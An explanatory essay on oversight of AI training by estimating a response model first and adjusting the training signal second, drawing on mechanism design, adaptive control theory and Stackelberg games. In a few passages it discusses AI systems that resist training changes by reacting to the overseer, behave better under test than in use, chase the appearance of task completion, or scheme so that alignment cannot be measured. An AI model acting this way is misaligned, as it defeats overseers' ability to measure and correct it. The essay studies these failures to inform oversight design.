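# Fitting a model of an AI system's behaviour before adjusting its training signal

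## How a scheme that estimates first and adjusts second works

Developers shape an AI system, such as a language model, mostly by training it. They reward some of its outputs, penalise others, and pick the examples it learns from. The *overseer* is whoever makes those choices, whether a person, a company's training team, or a second AI system acting for them. The *training signal* is everything the overseer can set to shape the system in training: rewards, penalties, and the choice and weighting of data.

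The overseer sets the signal but cares about the behaviour, and the link between the two is hard to see. For every training signal there is some behaviour that the system would end up with after training on it. That true relation is the *response map*, and nobody can read it off a neural network. An overseer can try to estimate it from data, though, and the fitted estimate is a *response model*. A *two-stage scheme* is oversight that fits a response model first and then chooses the training signal that the model says is best. (Model-free adjustment skips the fitting: the overseer tries signals and keeps those that score well.)

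*Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly aims to measure the factors that influence how a system learns and then use them as a means of control. The agenda also gives reasons why a system can score well in training and still act unsafely elsewhere. For instance, the inputs may change, or the reward may have been wrong from the start.

Only a response model can guide an adjustment, because only it covers training signals that the overseer has not used yet. It is easy to build a model of the system's current behaviour instead. For example, a developer might run ten thousand tests and learn precisely how often a language model flatters its users. The developer could not predict from those tests how often it would flatter them after another month of training with twice the penalty for flattery, because all the tests took place under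 one training signal.

### An actor with a bias

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules and rewards for agents with private information, to AI systems. In one of its examples, an AI actor faces a situation, represented by a number t, and picks an action, represented by a number a. Its favourite action is t + b, where b is its bias. Its utility, −(a − t − b)², falls with the square of the distance between a and t + b.

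The overseer would rather have the action t + w, and loses the square of any distance from it. (In the paper the overseer is a weaker AI monitor with a bias w of its own, working for a human who wants exactly t. The human therefore loses w² even when the monitor gets its way.)

The overseer adds a reward of −2(b − w)a. When b is larger than w, this is a constant penalty per unit of action. The actor then maximises −(a − t − b)² − 2(b − w)a. Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(a − t − b) − 2(b − w) = 0, so a = t + w. The penalty lowers the actor's favourite action by b − w in every situation, and the overseer does not need to know t.

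The overseer does need to know b. If it has only an estimate B, it sets the reward −2(B − w)a, and the actor chooses t + w + (b − B). The action misses by b − B, and the overseer's loss is (b − B)². As Bergemann and colleagues put it, the actor behaves as if its bias were the residual, the part that the estimate failed to capture. Acting on B as if it were exactly b is called *certainty equivalence*.

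The paper gives a baseline for judging how large a loss is tolerable. If t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an overseer can ignore rewards and force the actor to always take one fixed action, w + 1/2. The average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083. Estimating and adjusting is worthwhile only if its average loss is smaller.

The example also assumes that the overseer knows how strongly the actor weighs rewards against its own preference. A response model needs this information, which a description of current behaviour lacks. If the actor's utility is −k(a − t − b)², a larger k means that it cares more about its own preference. With no reward, it picks t + b whatever k is. Under the reward −2(b − w)a, it picks t + b − (b − w)/k. When b = 1 and w = 0, the actor lands on the target if k is 1. If k is 2, the reward corrects only half the bias and the action is t + 0.5. If k is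 1/2, the action is t − 1, which is as far off as it was without the reward, but on the other side. Watching the actor without rewards could give the overseer a precise estimate of b, but it would not reveal k, so the overseer could not predict which of these actions the reward would produce.

Bergemann and colleagues analyse the adjustment and assume the monitor has a perfect estimate, which is reasonable for their purposes. They fix k at 1 and have the monitor observe b directly. They suggest it might do this by reading the actor's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers.

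Whether a language model has a utility function to estimate depends on what "preferences" means, and the paper offers several readings. In the literal reading, a system's preferences are whatever its training reinforced. In a looser reading, "preferences" is shorthand for choices that are stable enough to predict, and the paper cites evidence that a utility function fits the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The looser reading is enough for a two-stage scheme, which only needs the choices to be regular. But according to the paper, measured preferences can depend on the prompt, so an estimate of b may hold for one way of asking and fail for another.

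### How the estimate goes wrong

The paper's framework is static, as its authors say, with no repeated rounds of estimating and adjusting. The numbers from here on come from simple arithmetic on the residual b − B, with invented values and w = 0, and are not from the paper.

The most familiar source of error is too little data. Suppose each observation of the actor's bias has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. An overseer who averages n observations then has an expected loss of 1/n, so 13 observations are enough to beat the fixed action and 100 reduce the loss to 0.01. However, observations made without any reward do not help the overseer estimate k, no matter how many there are, because they fit every value of k equally well. These observations lack *identifiability*, which means they cannot distinguish the true response map from the alternatives. To get it, the overseer has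 to vary the reward while estimating, which engineers call excitation.

*Misspecification* is error that remains even with unlimited data, because the true response map is not among the forms that the overseer considered. For example, suppose the actor's bias grows with the situation, so that b = t and the actor wants 2t. An overseer who assumes a constant bias will, with unlimited data, estimate it as the average, 0.5. The actor then picks 2t − 0.5, and the mean loss is 1/12, the same as for the fixed action. Adding −a² to the reward would work perfectly, because the actor would maximise −(a − 2t)² − a² and pick t every time, but an overseer who believes the bias is constant has no reason to try it.

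The response map can also *drift*, meaning that it changes over time for reasons other than the overseer's own adjustments. Users may bring new kinds of task, for example, or engineers may swap in a new base model. Suppose b rises by 0.1 a round and the overseer measures it perfectly once every ten rounds. The misses then grow from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 before the next measurement, and the mean loss is 0.285, more than three times the fixed action's loss. Refitting every five rounds cuts the mean loss to 0.06, which makes the scheme worthwhile again, but refitting every six rounds is too slow, with a mean loss of 0.092.

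*Induced change* is a shift in the response map that the overseer's own adjustment causes. Perhaps the actor learns to expect the charge and overshoots to cancel it. Let the bias in each round be 1 + g times the estimate on which the overseer last acted, where g is the strength of the reaction. The overseer starts from an estimate of 1, sees the new bias without error after each round, and takes it as the next estimate. The miss is then g after one adjustment, g² after two, and so on, with these losses:

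| Strength of the reaction (g) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 5.06 | 11.39 | 25.63 |

The overseer's repeated refits eventually match the actor's behaviour, at a bias of 2, if the actor reacts weakly to each adjustment. When the actor reacts strongly, every refit makes things worse, even though it is honest and accurate.

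The overseer with g = 1.5 is not doomed, though. Its trouble is that it keeps fitting what the actor does now. Had it written down which estimate led to which bias, two rounds would have been enough: an estimate of 1 led to a bias of 2.5, and an estimate of 2.5 led to a bias of 4.75, a slope of 1.5. The line b = 1 + 1.5B meets b = B at −2, and a reward built on B = −2 hits the target. That line is a response model. Repeated measurement of current behaviour starts at 1 and climbs away from −2 forever. (At g = 1 the lines never meet, and no reward of this form works.)

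Control engineers face the same problem. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) defines "Action Error" as the loss of performance that occurs when a neural network trained offline is put into use and its own actions change the states it encounters. One model in the paper was unbiased after fitting but still got the amplitude wrong in use, so a better fit would not have prevented the error.

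Economics offers limited help here. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* notes that most of the economic literature treats an agent's utility function as fixed, whereas reinforcement learning can change an AI's utility function in response to what the AI did. A system that is aware of its training may also want to avoid this change, and would then deliberately make b respond to the overseer.

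### Alignment as feedback control

An obvious answer to drift is to keep checking the system and correcting it. Engineers call this feedback control, and some researchers think that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, should be built around it. They argue that small errors in any plan fixed at the outset add up over many rounds of training. This matters most for systems that keep learning after release or help to build their own successors. If they are right, developers shouldn't rely entirely on installing exactly the right values at the start. They should instead start with a system that behaves decently, test it often, and correct it whenever it strays.

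Feedback can also work with a poor model. A thermostat, for example, holds a room at 20 degrees without a model of the building. Training is also easier to pause than most machinery. Developers can stop between rounds and test for as long as they like, while the reactions in a chemical plant continue as engineers decide what to adjust.

The actor with the unknown k shows how much error in the response model this scheme can tolerate. Suppose b is always 1 and the reward is −2Pa, where P is the charge. The overseer starts with P at 0 and, after each round, adds the miss it has just seen to P. If k is 2, the misses are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, converging to zero even though the overseer never learns k. If k is 1/2, the misses alternate between 1 and −1 forever. Adding only half the miss each time fixes this, and the misses then converge to zero for any k above 0.25. So the overseer doesn't need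 an accurate response model, but it still needs a rough idea of how strongly the charge affects the actor's behaviour.

The scheme also has to estimate whether a higher charge raises or lowers the action. In the case of induced change with g = 1.5, a higher charge raises the action, because the actor's reaction outweighs the charge. A controller that responds to a high action by raising the charge therefore keeps pushing the action higher, and taking smaller steps slows this down but doesn't stop it.

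*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) makes the formal case for estimating first and adjusting second. It argues that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which makes results hard to compare or generalise, while control theory has decades of methods for steering noisy systems with some guarantee attached. A toy model illustrates such a guarantee. Training changes a vector of model parameters x by an amount u, chosen by the optimiser, plus noise. A safety score y, such as toxicity, is a weighted sum of the parameters, c·x, plus more noise. The controller receives only y. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy readings, estimates x, and a feedback rule then sets u as if that estimate were exact. The separation principle, a classic theorem, guarantees that the filter and rule together give the lowest expected loss.

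That is certainty equivalence with a valid proof, but the proof assumes that the weights c are known. These weights state how the score depends on the parameters, which is most of what a two-stage scheme has to find out. The proof also assumes that the relation is linear, which is surely false for toxicity in a network with billions of interacting parameters. Perrier calls the model a toy and answers the objection about complexity by arguing that robust and stochastic control exist for systems that nobody can specify fully, and that even approximate models can yield useful safety bounds. That may be so, but a robust method needs a limit on how wrong the model can be, and someone has to supply that limit. To the objection that optimising a measure tends to spoil it (Goodhart's law), Perrier answers that every optimisation-based approach has this problem. That is true, but it offers little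 reassurance to someone about to use one.

Other work connecting control theory and neural networks is less relevant here than its vocabulary suggests. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, treat a network's layers as moments in time and its weights as the input that steers a signal through them, which turns training into a control problem. The problem is *open-loop*, meaning that the designer works out the whole input in advance, so it has little to do with changing a reward after seeing how the trained system behaves. *When control meets large language models* (2026) is more relevant. It reports that recent surveys describe human preference feedback, the ratings developers use to train chatbots, as a closed-loop signal. It also covers attempts to analyse language models for controllability and observability. Most of the argument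 against the feedback view concerns observability, which means, roughly, that one can infer the internal state from the outputs.

### Measuring the miss

A controller corrects the error it can measure. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that people can probably fix problems as long as they can see them, so the worlds to worry about are those where the loop of trying and fixing breaks down. Critics say it breaks down for alignment because nobody can reliably measure how far a model is from the target, and nobody has specified the target very precisely. Some add that a reliable measure would make control theory redundant, since developers can change any weight in the network and could simply train against that measure.

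A single measurement of how far the system's behaviour is from the target can require a whole training run. Even a reliable measurement doesn't show which change to the training signal would reduce that distance, so the scheme uses the response model to find out before adjusting the signal.

The example shows why feedback does not answer the core of the objection. Suppose the actor behaves a little better under test than in use, so the gauge fails to detect 0.4 of its bias. The overseer measures and adjusts every round until the reading is zero. However many rounds it runs, the real miss stays at 0.4 and the loss at 0.16, about twice that of the fixed action. This is misspecification again, this time in the overseer's assumptions about its gauge, and the zero reading would lead the overseer to think the adjustment had worked.

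*Alignment is not solved*, an essay by a researcher at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes what its author considers the best available way to measure misalignment. An auditing agent puts the model in a tempting scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get it to misbehave, and a separate judge model grades the transcript. The author calls the method very imperfect but useful. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025. The developers found that one dataset was making a model suspect that it was being tested. They removed it, and the final model was both less suspicious and less misaligned. They also added some training data and prompts aimed at reducing harmful behaviour by models acting as agents, and the measured rate fell to roughly zero. Using feedback to adjust the training signal therefore worked here, at least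 according to the measure that supplied the feedback.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems safely even when they are not trustworthy, gives a different account. It describes models that chase the appearance of having done the task. It presents their motives as a jumble that did well in training, with no coherent hidden goal, but still concludes that the problem would end in catastrophe if nobody solved it. The two accounts are compatible in principle, since one is mostly about the direction of change and the other about the level. But a controller needs the level, and researchers who study these systems disagree about it.

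Measurements of alignment may also become less reliable as models improve. Developers can still read and understand most of what their models write, but the Anthropic essay's author expects that to end. Alignment work would then feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is fairly hopeful about the trend and attributes part of the success to using models to monitor other models, which works because they have shown little sign of scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate) or colluding with each other. The post also warns that if models did start scheming, their awareness of their own situation would make it hard even to measure their alignment, let alone improve it.

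## Self-tuning controllers in engineering

Engineers have run two-stage schemes on real machines for more than fifty years. A controller is a rule that sets a machine's input from its measured output, for example a ship's rudder angle from its heading. An *adaptive controller* changes that rule as data come in. According to the lecture history *Adaptive Control* (2018), engineers in the 1950s and 1960s flew adaptive controllers on aircraft with little analysis, and the disasters included the crash of an X-15 rocket plane in November 1967. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) dates the first general proofs that such controllers could work to around 1980.

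### Estimate, compute, apply, repeat

The plainest example is the self-tuning regulator. In *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, Åström and Wittenmark (1973) took a machine with constant but unknown parameters and combined two standard tools, least squares to estimate the parameters and a formula for the best controller given those parameters. The machine's input corresponds to the training signal in the actor-overseer example, and its parameters describe the response map.

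Let y be the distance of the machine's output from its target and u the input. The next value of y is ay + bu, plus random noise. Suppose the engineers know that b is 1 but do not know a. At each step, the regulator finds the value of a that would have predicted the past values of y with the smallest total squared error. It then treats this estimate as exact and applies the input u = −ay, which would bring the next y to zero apart from the noise. The regulator records the new output and uses it to estimate a again.

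A small computer can fit the model without storing the whole record. It keeps the current estimate and a running total, S, of the squared outputs. After each step it adds the square of the previous output to S, then shifts the estimate by the prediction error times the previous output, divided by S. This method, *recursive least squares*, gives the same answer as refitting to all the data. As S grows, each new observation moves the estimate less.

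A self-tuning controller can be right even when its parameter estimate is wrong. In an example from *Self-Tuning Regulators* (Åström, 1975), part of each random shock returns one step later. Least squares treats this delayed part as the machine's own behaviour, so the estimate of a is biased. But the best controller also has to cancel the delayed part, and the bias provides exactly the correction needed. In Åström's simulation, the regulator's loss was very close to the minimum after 50 steps. *On Self-Tuning Regulators* proves a general theorem that if the estimates converge, the controller is the one that engineers would have computed from the true parameters.

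A wrong value of b can be harmless for a similar reason. Suppose the machine is really 1.2y + 1.0u, so the ideal controller is u = −1.2y, but the engineers assume b is 2. They start from u = −0.9y and refit a to the latest step each time. The controller's strength rises from 0.9 to 1.05 to 1.125 and approaches 1.2, while their estimate of a approaches 2.4, twice the true value. If they assume b is 0.4, however, the strength swings further from 1.2 with each refit. So a self-tuning regulator's good performance is weak evidence that its model is accurate.

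By 1975, Åström's list of applications for self-tuning controllers included a paper machine, an ore crusher and a supertanker, whose autopilot had been running for more than a year. The simplest version took about 30 lines of code. Engineers still had to choose some settings in advance, such as the number of model parameters, but Åström found this fairly easy in practice. The most common mistake was to attach a self-tuner to a control design that would have failed even with the true parameters.

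### How steady control hides the machine

When b is unknown too, good control can make the machine impossible to identify. The same machine, 1.2y + 1.0u, would move further and further from its target if left alone, but a fixed controller, u = −0.9y, keeps it stable. Since 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, each output is 0.3 times the previous one, plus noise.

Suppose a machine's next output is 1.2y + u, where y is the current output measured from the target and u is the input, and the controller sets u = −0.9y. An engineer might fit a model to a long record of this machine running and get 0.48y + 0.2u. This model fits the record as well as the true equation does, because both predict a next output of 0.3y under that controller. But it understates the effect of the input fivefold, so an engineer who used it to bring the next output to the target would choose u = −2.4y, which is far too strong. On the real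 machine, 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2, so each output is 20% further from the target than the last, and on the opposite side.

More data of the same kind would not help, since any a and b for which a − 0.9b = 0.3 fit equally well. Noise in the machine would not help either, because u would still be −0.9 times y. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, show more generally that if the input always follows u = Ky, nobody can distinguish a machine with parameters A and B from one with parameters A − KΔ and B + Δ, whatever Δ is. In the example, K is −0.9 and Δ is −0.8.

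To tell the two models apart, the engineer can add a random nudge v to the input, so that u = −0.9y + v. The next output is then 0.3y + 1.0v on the real machine, but the rival model predicts 0.3y + 0.2v. Larger nudges separate the models faster but disturb the output more. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the nudges have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 25 observations put the two values of b two standard errors apart, and the nudges raise the variance of the output by 25%. If the nudges have a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance rises by only 1%, but the engineer needs about 625 observations.

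*Persistent excitation* is the formal version of this condition. It requires the measured signals to vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction during every time window of a fixed length. Under u = −0.9y, all the pairs (y, u) lie on one straight line, so the data do not vary across it. The nudges spread the pairs off the line. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), persistent excitation makes the estimates converge to the true parameters, and it also protects against disturbances if it is strong enough relative to them.

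Changing the controller also supplies variation. From a single noiseless step under u = −2.4y, the engineer would learn that a − 2.4b = −1.2. Together with a − 0.9b = 0.3, this gives a = 1.2 and b = 1, so one bad step would be enough to reveal the error. A cautious change would have given the same information while keeping the machine stable. Under u = −y, the wrong model predicts that each output will be 0.28 times the last, but the true figure is 0.2, and the engineer can work out b from the difference.

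Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, argues that an estimated model is valid only for a limited range of controllers, so a change based on the model may make the machine unstable. Anderson and Gevers, in *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control*, therefore propose limiting how much each adjustment changes the controller. This limit seems the right default for any two-stage scheme whose data all come from one setting.

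### What theory guarantees for linear machines

Even with good data, some estimation error remains. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) bounds its effect for linear machines under certainty equivalence, where the controller is designed as if the estimates were exact. If the estimated parameters are within ε of the truth, the average cost exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times ε². The error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves the error and cuts the extra cost to a quarter.

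The result assumes that the machine is linear, with random noise that is independent from step to step, and that the cost is a known quadratic function of the machine's state and the input. The main version also assumes that the input can steer the machine from any state to any other. Finally, ε must already be below a threshold that depends on the machine.

A simplified calculation on the same machine, ignoring the cost of the input, shows why there has to be a threshold. If the engineer knows b but the estimate of a is off by m, each output is m times the last, plus noise, and its variance exceeds the minimum by a fraction m²/(1 − m²). Small errors roughly follow the square law, with an error of 0.1 adding about 1% to the variance and an error of 0.2 about 4%. Larger errors add much more. An error of 0.5 adds 33%, an error of 0.9 adds more than 400%, and an error of 1 makes the machine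 unstable.

Mania and colleagues compare certainty equivalence with an earlier *robust* controller, which explicitly allows for error in the model. The robust controller's performance loss is proportional to ε, which is worse than certainty equivalence when ε is small, but it keeps the machine stable at much larger errors. They conclude that robustness matters when the uncertainty is moderate. An overseer of an AI system is more likely to face moderate uncertainty than the small errors at which certainty equivalence does best.

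Their theorem takes the size of the error as given. Reducing the error requires excitation, which itself worsens performance, and Simchowitz and Foster calculate how small that loss can be. They measure *regret*, the total extra cost over T steps compared with using the best controller from the start. Suppose the engineer adds nudges with variance s². Leaving constants aside, the nudges add s² per step to the regret, or s²T in all. After T steps the squared error in the hidden direction is about 1/(s²T), so acting on the estimate for T steps adds about 1/s². The sum s²T + 1/s² is smallest when s² is 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. Over 10,000 steps that is 200 units, or 0.02 per step, and over a million steps it is 2,000 units, or 0.002 per step.

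Simchowitz and Foster prove that, in general, no method can make regret grow more slowly than √T, a rate that random nudges around the certainty-equivalent controller achieve. Their conditions resemble those of Mania and colleagues, except for a weaker requirement that some controller be able to keep the machine stable. The engineer must also see the machine's full state and have such a controller at the start. The method refits the model at intervals that double in length and shrinks the nudges over time.

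Their lower bound has an exception that helps to explain Åström's lucky bias. If the only aim is to bring y to zero, the best controller for the machine above is u = −1.2y. Under that controller, the models that fit the data are those with a = 1.2b, and u = −1.2y is the best controller for all of them except b = 0, so the engineer doesn't need to know b. Once the engineer also cares about the size of the input, the best controller differs from model to model, and the engineer has to accept worse control while exploring to find the right one.

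### Dynamics left out of the model

All these results assume that the true machine is among those the engineer considers. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated a case where this assumption fails. Their machine was nearly the simple one the controller assumed, but it had an extra component that was fast and heavily damped. The controller directly adjusted its two gains to make the machine imitate a chosen reference model. Rohrs and colleagues report similar results for other designs, including Åström and Wittenmark's self-tuning regulator.

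The controller changed each gain at a rate proportional to the tracking error multiplied by a measured signal. If the error and the signal oscillate at the same frequency, their product generally has a non-zero average, so the gain keeps growing. The system can remain stable despite this at frequencies where the machine responds promptly. At 16.1 radians per second, however, the whole machine, including the omitted component, responded half a cycle late, so every correction pushed the wrong way. When the researchers made the target oscillate at that frequency, the system became unstable. At 8 radians per second it settled, even though the target's oscillation was slightly larger.

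A second simulation held the target constant and added a small oscillating disturbance to the measured output. The output appeared to settle into a small, steady error, but one of the gains kept drifting until the system became unstable. An engineer watching only the output would have had little warning. Making the disturbance smaller only delayed the failure. The time to instability grew with the inverse square of the disturbance, so halving the disturbance would make the failure take four times as long to appear. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) point out that this slow instability is introduced by the adaptation and does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

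The journal printed a reply by Åström, who blamed poor excitation. A constant target supplies enough variation to determine only one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two. The pair could therefore end up anywhere along a curve, and disturbances pushed it along that curve until the controller failed. This is the same ambiguity as the line a − 0.9b = 0.3. Åström's advice, which he summed up as "don't fit a model to bad data", was to monitor the excitation and, when it was too weak, either add perturbations or switch the adaptation off.

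Rohrs and colleagues accepted that excitation could help but denied that it would solve every case. The oscillation at 16.1 radians per second caused the failure, even though it would have counted as sufficient excitation by the usual measure. The two sides disagreed less than the argument suggests, since Åström also wanted the excitation to be slow and strong. The engineer has to vary the input in the frequency range where the model is roughly right, and by enough to swamp disturbances. Choosing that range requires some idea of where the model is wrong.

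Another repair is *projection*, which keeps the estimates within limits that the engineer sets in advance. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that projection keeps the signals bounded in a class of simple machines that includes the Rohrs example, however the target changes. In the earlier example, an engineer who knew that b lay between 0.5 and 2 would have rejected the estimate of 0.2. Every model within those limits that fits the data leads to a controller that keeps the real machine stable. Projection requires prior knowledge, but rough limits are often enough.

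### Bursts after quiet periods

An adaptive controller can also run well for a long time, break into violent swings, and then recover. Engineers had reported such bursts since the 1970s, and Brian Anderson analysed them in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) and found them in several well-known estimation algorithms. Successful control can lead to bursts because it holds the machine steady. The data then carry little information, and small disturbances can move the estimates far without producing visible error.

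Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, shows that the size of a burst need not depend on the size of the disturbance. As a simple illustration, suppose an output equals a signal times an unknown parameter whose true value is 1. During a quiet period the signal is 0.01 and a disturbance adds 0.01 to the output, making it 0.02, so the estimator settles on a parameter of 2. Its predictions are perfect until the signal jumps to 1. It then predicts 2 when the output is about 1, an error about a hundred times the size of the disturbance. A disturbance ten times smaller could cause the same burst if the signal during the quiet period were also ten times smaller.

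The larger signal that exposes the error also provides the information needed to correct it, so the burst can end and another quiet period can begin. Tsakalis finds that the worst burst grows with the range of values the parameter might take. This is another argument for projection, because narrower limits reduce how far the estimate can drift.

A *dead zone* is a range of small errors that the controller ignores. In the version that *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) describes, the controller stops updating its estimates whenever the error is below a threshold, and the error converges to that threshold or below. This keeps small disturbances from changing the estimates, but the controller also ignores real information of the same size.

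Another repair adds a leak to the update, which steadily pulls the estimates back towards zero. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) describes a controller that performs very well without a leak, except that its internal parameters grow without limit under a persistent disturbance. A leak stops this growth, but *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that engineers can then no longer expect a reliable estimate of the true parameter. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants a stable machine, but an overseer needs the estimate to predict the effect of a new training signal. Of these repairs, only deliberate excitation improves the estimate by supplying new information.

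### Machines that change

Ordinary least squares gives an observation from last year as much weight as one from today. If the machine wears out or its raw materials change, the old data no longer describe it accurately. Engineers handle this with a *forgetting factor*, a number slightly below 1. The regulator multiplies the running total S by this factor before adding each new observation. With a factor of 0.99, an observation loses 1% of its weight at every step, and the estimate is based on roughly the last 100 observations, compared with about the last 10 for a factor of 0.9.

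A short memory makes the estimate noisy and a long one makes it late. Suppose a parameter rises by 0.01 a step, and each observation measures it directly with a random error of standard deviation 1. The average squared error of the estimate then has two parts:

| Forgetting factor | From noise | From lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.111 | 0.002 | 0.113 |
| 0.93 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.054 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.980 | 0.985 |

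A forgetting factor of about 0.93 is best here. If the parameter stopped moving, 0.99 would be the best of the three by a wide margin. The right choice depends on how fast the machine changes, which the engineer has to guess or estimate separately. Åström lists the rate of forgetting among the settings that engineers must choose in advance.

Forgetting also makes quiet periods more dangerous. With a forgetting factor of 0.95 and a typical squared output of 1, S settles at 20 and each new observation supplies 5% of the estimate. If the output then stays at zero for 100 steps, S falls to about 0.12, and the next ordinary observation supplies 90% of the estimate, however noisy it is. The regulator has discarded good data and gained no new information, so it makes sense to stop forgetting when the excitation stops.

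Even a perfect memory rule cannot detect a change that leaves no trace in the data. Tsakalis describes the estimator as "blind" during periods of weak excitation: the true parameter can move in a direction that the current signals do not reveal, and the error appears only when the signals change. Dead zones offer some protection when the machine is fixed, but they do not guarantee it when the machine is changing. According to his analysis, slower change does not reduce the worst burst, because a slow parameter can move just as far if the weak excitation lasts long enough.

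For a fixed machine, the engineer can shrink the nudges over time because the old data stay valid. If the machine changes, so that data are useful for only n steps, the calculation that gave a total loss of 2√T for a fixed machine gives a loss of about 2/√n per step for as long as the machine runs. With n at 10,000 that is 0.02 per step, and with n at 100 it is 0.2. An overseer of a changing system therefore has to keep experimenting, and the loss per step is greater the faster the system changes.

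### What a neural network does not satisfy

The most obvious gap is linearity, since nobody has reason to expect that doubling a penalty will double its effect on a language model's behaviour. A linear response model may still work for small adjustments, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. But the overseer can then use the model only for training signals near those already tried, and can't work out from the linear theory how near they must be.

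Omitted dynamics are also harder to guard against. Engineers know that their models of physical machines usually go wrong at high frequencies, so they can avoid inputs that change quickly. An overseer has no comparable rule for where a response model of a neural network will fail. Limits for projection are hard to set for the same reason. An engineer can often infer from physics that a parameter must be positive and below some value, but an overseer may not know even the sign of a reward's effect on a network's behaviour.

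The theorems also assume that the engineer measures the state and knows the cost function, and that the noise is independent from step to step, so it averages out. If a behavioural test always misses the same misconduct, like the faulty gauge in the actor-overseer example, its error does not average out.

The worked example needed between 25 and 625 observations to estimate one parameter. A regulator can collect that many in minutes, but if each observation is a full training run, even 25 may be too many. Unlike the operators of an ore crusher, developers can save a network and train copies of it under different signals. They can therefore vary the signal widely without exposing users to the results, though this excitation takes computing time. However, the copies have to respond as the deployed system would, and small copies that take less computing time to train may not.

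An ore crusher's parameters also do not depend on what the engineer believes about them, so none of the guarantees above covers a system whose parameters change because of those beliefs.

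## Estimating how an agent responds to incentives

Unlike an ore crusher, an agent with preferences may well have a stake in what others learn about it. Game theorists study this with *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees that move and picks the response that suits it best. For example, a tax authority leads when it announces its audit rules before people file their returns. A leader can plan well if it knows how the follower would respond to each possible move, but it usually has to learn this from the responses it gets.

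Such a game can be read as a model of oversight in which the leader is the overseer, the leader's move is the training signal, the follower is the trained system, and the follower's rule for responding is the response map. The comparison is loose, because most of these followers respond at once from fixed preferences, while training changes a network gradually and may change its preferences too. *Adaptive learning in two-player Stackelberg games with application to network security* (Yang, Poovendran and Hespanha, 2021) is the closest match to a two-stage scheme, but it was written with attacks on computer networks in mind, so it applies to AI training only by analogy.

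### Fitting the follower's response

In this set-up, the leader knows its own costs but not the follower's. It assumes that the follower's response to a move r is a weighted sum, θ₁F₁(r) + θ₂F₂(r) + …. The leader chooses the functions F in advance and has to estimate the weights θ. Each function might cover one small region of the possible moves, and with enough of them the sum can approximate any continuous response.

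After each move, the leader compares the actual response and cost with those its current weights predicted. The *observation error* combines these two gaps. The leader then shifts the weights in the direction that reduces this error fastest, while keeping them within preset limits.

The biased actor from the earlier example fits this form. Under the reward −2Pa, its action exceeds t by b − P/k, which is a weighted sum of 1 and −P with weights b and 1/k. Suppose the true weights are 1 and 0.5, but the overseer initially guesses 1 and 1. It sets the charge P at 1 to get the action t, but the action comes out 0.5 too high. Many pairs of weights are consistent with this result, and the overseer moves to the pair nearest its original guess, which is 1.25 and 0.75.

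The first weight is now further from the truth, but the pair as a whole has moved closer, from a distance of 0.5 to about 0.35. The pair gets closer because the pairs that fit the observation form a straight line containing the true pair, and a perpendicular step towards a line reduces the distance to every point on it. Yang and colleagues prove the same for their continuous version. The squared parameter error falls at a rate of at least 2λ times the squared observation error, where λ is the speed of learning, however the leader moves.

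So the leader can't keep making bad predictions forever, because each one reduces the parameter error, which is finite. The scheme also has a switch, much like the dead zone in an adaptive controller, that turns learning on when the observation error reaches an upper threshold and off when it falls to a lower one. The gap between the thresholds prevents learning from turning on and off rapidly. After some finite time, the weights stop changing for good and the observation error stays below the upper threshold. That time could be very long. With the settings in the paper's simulations, an initial squared parameter error of 1 would allow up to 25 million units of learning time, although the two-link simulation described below settled within 10,000.

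Meanwhile the leader improves its move by gradient descent, taking small steps in the direction that lowers its cost fastest. It can compute this direction only for the *predicted* cost, so it treats the current weights as exact, which is certainty equivalence again. The moves approach a point where no small change would lower the predicted cost to first order. That point could be only a local optimum, and it could be an optimum only in the model.

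### Good predictions from wrong weights

The guarantee covers predictions only at the moves the leader actually makes. Predictions at other moves can be wrong, and so can the weights.

If the overseer in the actor example continues in the same way, its charge goes from 1 to 1.67, then 1.91, and approaches the correct value of 2. But its estimated weights settle at about 1.31 and 0.65, while the true weights are 1 and 0.5. Both pairs predict a perfect hit at a charge of 2, so the overseer has no reason to doubt its estimate.

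Suppose the overseer now wants a different action, t − 1. Its weights imply a charge of about 3.53, but the actor responds with t − 0.77, a miss of 0.23. The purpose of a response model is to predict responses to signals the overseer hasn't tried, and here it gets those wrong.

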